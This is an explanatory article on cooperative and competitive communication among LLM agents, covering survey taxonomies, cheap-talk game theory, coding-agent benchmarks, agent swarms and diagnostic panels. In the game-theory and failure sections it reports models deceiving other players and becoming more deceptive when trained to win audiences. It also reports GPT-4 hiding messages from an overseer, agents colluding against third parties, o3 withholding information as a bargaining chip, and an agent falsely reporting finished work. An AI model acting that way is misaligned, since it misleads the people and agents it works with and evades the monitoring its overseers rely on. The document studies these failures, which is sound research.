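# Cooperative and competitive communication among LLM agents

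## What makes communication between agents cooperative or competitive

LLM agents now often work in groups and write messages to one another. In some groups, all the agents work toward the same result, such as a piece of software. In others, they argue against each other, bargain, or compete for customers. Both kinds of group write in ordinary sentences, and their messages can look much alike. For example, a reviewer on the same team and a rival seller may both write that a claim is false.

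A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is such a model acting over several steps, with instructions, a memory and often tools. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems with several such agents, describes how a single agent can break a large task into smaller goals, call outside tools, and keep information in the conversation or an external database. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) lists the agent's objective separately from its model. Two copies of one model can therefore have opposing objectives and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

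The simplest channel for communication between agents is a shared history. The agents take turns, and each reads everything written so far before adding its own message. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou et al., 2025) notes that with strict turn-taking, waiting time grows with the number of turns and an early mistake passes into every later step. Agents can also send direct messages to particular recipients, or post to a common store (a "blackboard", in practice often a set of shared files) from which the others take what they need. MetaGPT, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, uses a store of this kind, and each agent subscribes only to messages that fit its role. None of these channels determines whether the agents are on the same side, and a shared history, for example, works equally well for a software team and a debate.

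### Where the surveys put debate

In their survey, Guo and colleagues divide communication between agents into three paradigms. Cooperative agents exchange information in pursuit of a shared goal. Agents in a debate present and defend their own viewpoints and criticise those of others. Guo and colleagues recommend debate for reaching a consensus or a more refined solution. Competitive agents pursue their own goals, which may conflict with those of other agents.

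Sorting communication into cooperation, competition and debate is useful, but the categories overlap. The first two describe agents' goals, while debate is an activity agents can engage in whatever their goals are. Later surveys classify debate differently. Yan and colleagues divide cooperation into direct cooperation and "cooperation through debate", with fact-checking as an example of the latter, but they list a system built for competitive debate against humans under competition. Tran and colleagues classify debate as competition but concede that it can serve a collective goal. In their example, two agents argue opposing views before a third agent, which acts as judge. They count the link between the debaters as competitive and each debater's link to the judge as cooperative.

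The survey's competitive category also includes LEGO, a system in which one agent drafts an explanation and another criticises it so that the first can improve it. The critic seems to gain nothing if the explanation stays bad. The formal definition of competition doesn't help much, since it requires only that the agents' objectives differ. A writer, a translator and a researcher working on one academic paper also have different objectives, yet the survey uses them as an example of cooperation.

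Tran and colleagues add a third type, "coopetition", in which agents collaborate on some matters and compete on others. Negotiation is the main example, because the parties value the issues differently and each can give up what it values less. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) applies the same word to people working with agents, and Yan and colleagues call such goals "mixed". *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also separates cooperation, competition and mixed motives, and notes that agents in adversarial games may use messages to mislead opponents or form temporary alliances.

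### Payoffs, stance and manner

Most of the disagreement about what makes communication cooperative or competitive goes away when we distinguish an agent's payoffs (what it gains from), its stance (which position it argues) and its manner (how it talks).

Agents' payoffs can be shared, mixed or opposed. Agents have a shared objective when the same result counts as success or failure for all of them. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is another's equal loss. Mixed-motive games lie between these, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect the great majority of real strategic interactions to be mixed-motive. They also warn against mistaking matching desires for a shared objective. Two agents that want the same prize have a shared objective if they can only win it together, but not if only one of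 them can win it.

Whether a game is zero-sum also depends on how payoffs are measured. In one simulation that Tran and colleagues describe, two agents manage restaurants that compete for 50 customers. If all 50 eat out every day, the game is zero-sum in customers, but it may well be mixed-motive in profit, since a price war could leave both restaurants poorer.

An agent's stance is separate from its incentives, because a designer can assign it. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) presents PERSUASIO, a platform for debates on British politics in which each speaker receives a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint. The debate ends when a speaker concedes or retracts its claim, or when the turns run out. The assignment determines what each agent argues for but attaches no reward to success. Similarly, a diagnostic panel may appoint one agent to argue against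 the leading diagnosis, although every agent succeeds only if the final diagnosis is right.

The philosophers of argument Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe drew a related distinction in a 1995 book, which classified dialogues by their starting situation, each participant's goal, and the goal of the dialogue as a whole. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinions. Each party tries to persuade the other, while the dialogue as a whole serves to resolve or clarify the issue. An inquiry starts from a lack of proof, and the participants gather and verify evidence until they can prove the hypothesis, disprove it, or show that the evidence is insufficient.

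Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, calls persuasion adversarial and inquiry cooperative, and notes that a persuader presents only the information that helps its own thesis or damages the opponent's. A group can therefore lose information when it appoints a dissenter, even if all its members share the same payoffs, because the dissenter leaves out whatever supports the majority. In an ordinary debate, by contrast, the debater is really trying to persuade a third party, either an audience or a referee, and an argument may succeed without being very rational (Walton, 1993, *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*).

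Walton's list also includes the quarrel, in which each side mainly attacks the other. A wage negotiation can become a quarrel while the money at stake stays the same, which is a good reason to treat manner separately from stakes. *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025) adds experimental evidence from simulated debates in which pairs of LLM agents argued until they agreed, with one agent behaving toxically in some runs. Agreement took 9.40 arguments on average without toxicity, 11.30 with mild toxicity and 11.76 with moderate toxicity, an increase of roughly 20 to 25 per cent. Heavy toxicity yielded too few usable debates because the models' safety filters kept triggering refusals.

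A follow-up, *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), reproduced the longer debates with other models and found that the toxic agent won significantly more often than its civil opponent. An agent won by persuading its opponent, which is not evidence that it was right.

The table sorts cases by the agents' payoffs and their stance. Mixed-motive cases, such as a buyer and a seller who both want a deal but disagree about the price, fall between its rows. Agents in any cell can be polite or rude.

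| | Same stance | Opposed stance |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared payoffs** | Programmer and tester agents work on one product | One agent on a diagnostic panel argues against the leading diagnosis |
| **Opposed payoffs** | Two sellers both tell a customer that a product is worth buying, and only one makes the sale | Two debaters defend different answers, and only the one that convinces the judge scores |

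The fact-checking debates that Yan and colleagues count as cooperation belong at the top right, while a debate in which each side gains only by persuading the judge belongs at the bottom right. The two kinds of debate could produce identical transcripts, so readers can't determine the payoffs from the text alone.

### An instruction to win and a reward for winning

An LLM agent's payoff is often only a sentence in its prompt, whereas the money people play for exists outside the conversation. In the noughts-and-crosses matches of LLMArena, a set of test games that Tran and colleagues describe, the instruction to compete is in the two agents' system prompts.

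*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tested 18 models on similar small two-player games. The prompt states how many points each combination of choices earns, and the model then picks an action and writes a message to the other player. In the paper's illustration, the model picks action A and writes "I've decided to choose B." The model misled the other player to earn points that had no value outside the prompt and were not used to train it.

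Training models to win over an audience can make them more deceptive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models for success with simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. These shifts appeared even when the models were told to remain truthful.

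That last finding is the reason to distinguish agents instructed to compete from agents trained to compete. An experiment that only instructs agents to compete measures how they follow an instruction, and a friendlier instruction may undo the effect. A model trained on its wins may keep the behavior that helped it win, regardless of the prompt. Many studies of "competing" agents rely only on instructions, so their results don't automatically carry over to agents that a company has tuned on sales.

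### Cheap talk

Economists' standard model of how payoffs affect what cheap talk can achieve comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender writes a message, the receiver acts, and the action determines both their payoffs.

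In a simple example, there are two routes, left and right. Exactly one is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. The sender knows which it is. The receiver has to choose a route and, without help, picks the open one half the time.

Suppose first that payoffs are shared, so both agents gain if the receiver gets through. The sender names the open route, the receiver takes it, and the chance of success rises from 50 to 100 per cent. Neither agent can do better by acting differently. The receiver can trust the message because it knows the sender has no reason to lie.

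Now suppose the sender gains if and only if the receiver picks the blocked route. If the receiver believed the message, the sender would recommend the blocked route. A receiver who expected this would take the other route, so the sender would then do better to recommend the open one. This back-and-forth stops only when the message is unrelated to which route is open.

A little algebra makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the sender writes "left" when the left route is open, and q the probability that it writes "left" when the right route is open. A receiver who knows p and q and chooses as well as possible succeeds with probability

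½ × (1 + |p − q|).

The receiver succeeds 100 per cent of the time whether the sender is always honest (p = 1, q = 0) or always lies (p = 0, q = 1), since the receiver can reverse a message it knows is false. Any difference between p and q raises the success rate above 50 per cent, so a sender with opposed payoffs makes them equal. The receiver then loses nothing by ignoring the message, and success stays at 50 per cent. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Wolitzky (2024) states more generally in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game between sender and receiver gives the same payoffs as babbling.

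Babbling is an equilibrium even when payoffs are shared. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to write anything but noise, which the receiver is then right to ignore. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this outcome absurd for players who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. LLM agents share a language from their training, so there is little reason to expect them to babble to a teammate.

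Agents have mixed motives when their interests only partly align. For example, an agent might ask a scheduler for computing time. It needs between 0 and 1 hour, with every amount equally likely. The scheduler wants to grant exactly what the agent needs, but the agent wants 0.1 hours more. For each, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the time granted and the time it wants granted. Exact requests cannot work because the agent would add 0.1 hours, the scheduler would deduct them, and the agent would then add more.

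A coarse vocabulary does work. Suppose the agent writes "little" if it needs less than 0.3 hours and "much" if it needs more, and the scheduler grants the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65 hours. An agent that needs exactly 0.3 hours would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants. Agents that need less prefer the smaller grant and those that need more prefer the larger one, so no agent gains by using the wrong word.

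The figures follow from a formula in Wolitzky's lecture. Halving the agent's bias to 0.05 hours makes a vocabulary of three words possible. Raising it to 0.25 rules out even two words, leaving only babbling. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that messages reveal only which range the truth lies in, and that they can be more informative as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

Some evidence suggests that real behaviour follows a similar pattern. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in LLM advisers, cites a 2006 laboratory experiment by Cai and Wang in which people transmitted less information as their interests diverged. It also cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024) in which learning programs tended to do the same. The theory assumes that players lie whenever lying benefits them, but Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than that, and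 question each other less too. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is also true of LLM agents.

The negative result for opposed payoffs applies only to a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's. In a debate, the two debaters' interests oppose each other, and the judge is a third party who can compare what they say. Wolitzky gives a case in which a receiver learns the whole truth from two informed senders. If their reports disagree, the receiver takes an action that both of them dislike, so both report honestly. This requires an action that is the worst possible for both senders, which Wolitzky acknowledges may not be realistic.

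The result also holds only if nobody can check the messages. If a tester agent attaches a log that the programmer can rerun, the programmer can check the tester's report, so it is more than cheap talk.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents fail in different ways under different payoff structures. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures by how the agents' objectives relate and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

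Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to choose compatible actions. In the report's driving example, one GPT-3.5 model was trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5 per cent), while models without this training failed in 2 of 40 (5 per cent). The pair failed because their conventions, each sound on its own, were incompatible and they exchanged no messages to settle on one, not because GPT-3.5 is an old, weak model. With shared payoffs, a single announcement would have been enough, as in the example of the two routes.

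The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome between agents with mixed motives in which at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and overfishing that empties a shared fishery. Messages help less when motives are mixed, because an agent may promise restraint and then take more.

Agents collude when they are meant to compete but instead cooperate at a third party's expense, as when rival firms keep prices high and customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' objectives and may get worse as agents become more capable.

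Collusion also undermines efforts to police agents by monitoring their messages. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues that the report describes, one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another model to decode while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-2 could not do this at all. GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, got its messages through undetected 26 per cent of the time without any training in the technique.

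## Software teams building one product

Software development was one of the first jobs researchers gave to teams of LLM agents. The agents share the goal of producing a working program, and anyone can check whether it works by running it.

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) modelled their system, MetaGPT, on a software company. A product manager agent turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect agent turns that document into a list of files, data structures and the interfaces through which parts of the program call one another. A project manager agent assigns the work, an engineer agent writes the code, and a tester agent writes tests for it. ChatDev, another system from 2023, also assigned company roles to its agents, but they discussed the work with one another instead of passing on documents.

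Hong and colleagues chose documents over free conversation to avoid several problems. One is distortion, as in Chinese whispers. If one model makes up a detail, the next reads it as fact and builds on it. Another is omission, which is less likely when the architect has to fill in a template with a place for every interface. Free conversation also invites small talk, and the paper includes a mock exchange in which the architect asks the product manager about lunch. Finally, reading everything would overload an agent, so MetaGPT's agents subscribe to documents by role. Each starts work once it has all the documents it depends on.

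On seven small software projects, human raters gave MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 for running properly, compared with 2.25 for ChatDev's. People had to correct MetaGPT's code 0.83 times per project, compared with 2.5 times for ChatDev's. But MetaGPT's engineer could also run its code and retry up to three times to fix errors. Without this feature, MetaGPT still scored 3.67, but its code needed 2.25 corrections per project. So running the code accounted for most of the reduction in human corrections. The higher score for running properly may be partly due to the documents, although MetaGPT also had planning stages that ChatDev lacked.

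The extra roles also seemed to help. On two tasks, an engineer agent working alone scored 1 out of 4 at a cost of $0.92, while a team of four agents scored 4 at a cost of $1.39.

### Two agents, one repository

MetaGPT's designers decided in advance which agent would write what and who would read it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) left those decisions to the agents. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two coding agents start from the same code and each adds one feature. An agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. In one task, the first agent has to keep images editable after saving, and the second has to back up any file that a save would overwrite. Both need to change the same part of the program.

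When the agents finish, the benchmark merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. A small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as formatting differences. If the changes still conflict, both agents fail. Every task is solvable, because the researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features.

The baseline is one agent that adds both features by itself. GPT-5 succeeded on 48 per cent of tasks alone and 28 per cent in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47 to 26 per cent, and MiniMax-M2 from 36 to 14 per cent. The average drop depends on the method of averaging. It is 30 per cent in the paper's abstract and 41 per cent in an appendix that weights all levels of difficulty equally. Across all five models, total successes fell from 1,039 to 558, or by 46 per cent.

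Splitting a job between two people causes problems too, so a fall in the success rate wouldn't by itself prove that agents are bad teammates. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues compared the agents with pairs of human developers under the same constraints. The human pairs solved 9 out of 10 tasks, while the agents solved 3 out of 10. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature when working alone, so coding difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

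The agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. Yet GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9 per cent of tasks whether or not they could send messages. The average success rate across the five models was 17.1 per cent with messages and 17.6 per cent without, a difference too small to be significant.

Messages helped most of the models avoid editing the same lines. When a pair exchanged a plan in the first turn, its edits conflicted in 29.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. But code can merge cleanly and still not work. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

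Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42 per cent).** One agent clearly described what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Broken commitments (32 per cent).** One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had finished. The merged code contained no such check.
- **Poor communication (26 per cent).** One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

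These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, so the ranking is rough. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes an exchange that shows how fluent replies can hide a failure. One agent warned that the merge would fail if its partner copied a certain header and the first agent's code into its own branch. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both.

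Because the agents work on separate copies, neither can check the other's reports, so their messages are cheap talk. This should do little harm when the agents share payoffs, but only if the sender knows the truth and does what it says it will do. An agent that mistakenly reports that it has finished a change can mislead its partner as badly as one that lies.

Khatua and colleagues also suspect that training makes the receiving agent less likely to trust its partner's messages. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify, but here they have to rely on a partner's word. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. They propose putting something checkable in the message, such as the exact definition of a new function. Better prompts brought only marginal gains.

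In a small test on 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

### Unwilling or unable

An agent that leaves a question unanswered may have failed to notice it, or may have put its own feature first. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated these explanations in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with a task much simpler than programming. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four of the 100 pieces of information spread across the group. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like, without penalty, and they keep a copy of everything they send.

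All the agents are prompted to cooperate and maximise the system's overall revenue. However, the environment credits the revenue from each task to the agent that submits it, and shows the agents one another's earnings. Sending information doesn't change the sender's earnings, so a purely selfish agent would be indifferent between sending and withholding it. An agent that follows the instruction should always send it.

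An agent plays best by asking for everything it needs in one round and submitting in the next, so each task takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that played this way finished 204. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that ceiling and o3-mini 50 per cent, but OpenAI's more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent. Across the eight models tested, general capability didn't predict the result, though eight models are too few to rule out a link.

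To find out why the models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software makes all the requests and the agents decide whether to answer them, so a low score points to withholding. In the other, the software answers every request truthfully and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score points to inability. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of the ceiling.

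| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it and using it, while o3 was the reverse. Consistent with this, o3 wrote explicitly about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3 per cent of its private reasoning notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market.

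When senders earned $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output almost tripled, to about half the ceiling. This is good evidence that o3 had been able to share all along. But spelling out the best policy (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) also raised its output, by 83 per cent, without changing any payoffs. Some of what looks like unwillingness to share may therefore be a failure to work out what "cooperate" required.

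I'd be more careful about o3-mini.

The evidence for withholding is weaker there, because o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests when nothing was automated. Its output fell only when the software began sending requests to every listed holder in every round, so the volume of messages may have caused the drop.

### Larger teams and newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes much larger teams, built from five of the company's Claude models. Swarms of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The agents had nothing to gain by blocking one another, unlike the coding agents that Anthropic gave incompatible tasks in another experiment.

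The games were all bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. It made little difference whether the prompt told the agents to form their own teams, prescribed the types of team or put one agent in charge as CEO. The models differed in how they coordinated, which Anthropic measured in two ways. The merge rate is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that end up in the main version. Code sharing is how much of the code in an agent's files comes from other agents. A score of zero means the agent works only in files that no other agent touches.

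The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but merged little. In the 80-agent swarms, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Agents that never edit the same file can't make conflicting edits, so they can merge their work without understanding anyone else's. Some successful pairs in CooperBench similarly divided a file into separate ranges of lines. This prevents conflicting edits but can't ensure that the parts work together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

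Using copies of one model creates a further problem, because copies in the same situation can make the same choice. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". This differs from conformity, in which an agent gives up its own answer for other agents' answers.

Anthropic's other swarm had a job that was easier to divide. Its 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum for coordinating and reviewing one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21.

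The swarm used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm used fewer tokens per flaw, about 100,000 compared with 310,000, but the independent agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

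The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so the methods complement each other. Measuring the forum's value would require a comparison with 45 agents that had the same freedom to search but could not communicate.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, made the comparison more systematically, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with the same tools and prompts and a matched computation budget. It compared a single agent with four team structures: independent agents whose outputs the system simply joined, agents under a coordinator, agents that all messaged one another, and a mixture of the last two. The table shows how the worst and best team structures compared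 with the single agent, in relative terms.

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software issues | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

A financial analysis can be split into parts, with one agent reading regulatory filings while others look into different sources and a coordinator puts the findings together. By contrast, crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and built the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were instantly available, and used up its budget on messages.

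Software issues fall between these extremes, and every team structure did slightly worse than one agent. The study used only 20 issues per combination, so the smallest losses may be noise. Kim and colleagues argue that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to gain and the overhead of coordination stays the same. But on the office tasks a single agent already scored 63 per cent, and the best team still did better.

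Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on software projects, that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar limit on team size among agents developing web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. The team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not produce the best application.

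### Opposed stances in bug fixing

All of these teams shared an objective and, broadly, a stance. *SWE-Debate* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) kept the shared objective but had the agents argue. The system fixes bugs in large programs, where the hard part is often finding the right place to make the change. It first maps the dependencies between parts of the code, then follows them to produce several possible traces of the fault. Agents rank the traces and vote for one. Five agents then each propose a fix, defend it and criticise the others' proposals, and a further agent combines the results into a single plan. Li, Gu and colleagues call this competition, but no agent gains anything if its proposal wins.

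In one example from Django, a web framework, users couldn't replace a built-in method with their own version. A single agent chose the obvious fix, which was to change the method itself. In the debate, one agent defended that fix, while another correctly argued for changing the code that registers fields, because it was overwriting the users' version.

On 500 real software issues, the system solved 41.4 per cent. The best other systems using the same model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 38.8 per cent, or 13 fewer issues. Removing the debate lowered the success rate by 4.2 percentage points, and removing the multiple fault traces lowered it by 10, so having several candidate explanations helped more than debating them. Some of the 4.2 points may come from the extra computation a debate uses, since Li and colleagues didn't compare it with five agents that used the same amount of computation without debating.

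## Diagnostic panels with an appointed dissenter

Doctors sometimes misdiagnose patients because they fix on a first impression (anchoring) or stop looking for other explanations too early (premature closure). One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the leading diagnosis. Several research groups have built panels of LLM agents that include this role. The agents share an objective, but the designer decides in advance which one will disagree, whereas in SWE-Debate each agent defended the fix it had proposed.

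### Microsoft's five-role panel

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) simulates a panel of five doctors, with a single language model playing all of them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses.
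- Dr. Challenger is the devil's advocate. It looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

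After a discussion, the panel agrees either to ask up to five questions, order up to three tests or commit to a diagnosis. It commits only when its certainty passes a threshold. Otherwise, it discusses the case again once it has the answers or test results.

To test the system, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive benchmark, SDBench. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the panel orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the panel was on the wrong track. Another model grades the final diagnosis, which counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as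 the published one. Each case costs $300 per visit plus the estimated price of the tests.

### An invented case

The patient and prices in this example are fictional. A 50-year-old woman has lost weight, feels tired and gets dizzy when she stands up. Her sodium is low and her potassium slightly high. Dr. Hypothesis suspects that too much antidiuretic hormone is making her retain water. Some lung tumours produce this hormone, so Dr. Test-Chooser proposes a $600 chest scan.

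Dr. Challenger objects that this hormone would explain the low sodium but not the high potassium or the dizziness. Failing adrenal glands would explain all three. They would also produce too little cortisol, which a $50 blood test can measure. The panel orders that test instead of the scan, and it shows very low cortisol.

Adrenal failure is now the leading diagnosis. The panel next measures ACTH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands. The level is high, so the pituitary is working and the fault lies in the adrenal glands. But Dr. Challenger is still instructed to attack the leading diagnosis, so it suggests that a pituitary tumour might be responsible and asks for a $1,500 brain scan.

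A failing pituitary would have released little ACTH, so the scan is very unlikely to change the diagnosis. The panel will waste $1,500 on the scan unless Dr. Stewardship vetoes it. Dr. Challenger's first objection was useful because it identified findings that the leading diagnosis couldn't explain and a cheap test that could change the panel's next step.

### Accuracy and cost

Nori and colleagues ran the panel on OpenAI's o3 and compared it with o3 alone and with physicians.

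| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 most recent cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or the United Kingdom and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because a search might have turned up the answers to the published cases. At work, a generalist can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, so the physicians' score is a poor guide to how well they would do in practice.

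The comparison with o3 alone is more informative about the panel. Without a budget, the panel solved about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 did, but this difference is not statistically significant. The 40 per cent fall in cost is significant. Combining several panels also raised accuracy significantly, but Nori and colleagues don't compare this with combining several runs of o3 alone.

None of these figures isolates the dissenter's effect, because no version of the panel leaves out only Dr. Challenger. The panel also differed from o3 alone in several other ways. For example, o3 alone received a minimal prompt with nothing about costs or keeping a list of alternatives.

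After reading through cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, Nori and colleagues credit both Dr. Hypothesis's list and Dr. Challenger's objections with getting the panel to change course. In their example, however, Dr. Hypothesis made the difference. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected that antibiotics had poisoned the patient, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. On the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin in the first round. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

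The paper also includes a full transcript of another case, that of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The panel first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would point to the rare Erdheim-Chester disease, but agreed to start with a blood test for IgG4 because it was quicker and cheaper. The result was normal, and the panel then ordered a biopsy and bone X-rays, which confirmed Erdheim-Chester disease. Dr. Challenger had named the disease early on, but Dr. Hypothesis had already listed it second. In both rounds of testing, Dr. Challenger's recorded comments supported the tests the others had chosen.

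In October 2026, *Science* published an updated study that used GPT-5. The results were similar, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9 per cent of the 304 cases at $8,409 per case, and the panel solved 83.2 per cent at $5,430. Physicians who could consult references solved about 36 per cent at $4,725.

The update also added 325 cases from emergency departments. The panel solved about 80 per cent of them, and physicians solved 47 per cent. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the panel's gains remain limited in emergencies.

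### When the first diagnosis is always wrong

In an earlier experiment, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the devil's advocate a more central role. For *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, they collected 15 published cases in which a cognitive bias had led doctors to the wrong diagnosis, and added one unpublished case that the model could not have seen in training. The agents all ran on GPT-4 Turbo and received only the information available up to the doctors' first diagnosis.

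Ke and colleagues tested a group of three agents. One played a junior doctor who jumps to conclusions but accepts feedback, a second junior doctor acted as devil's advocate, and a recorder summarised the discussion. They also tested two larger groups, one with a specialist and one with a senior doctor who looked for cognitive biases. Each group discussed every case five times, for a total of 80 discussions.

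| Group | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| With a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| With a senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |

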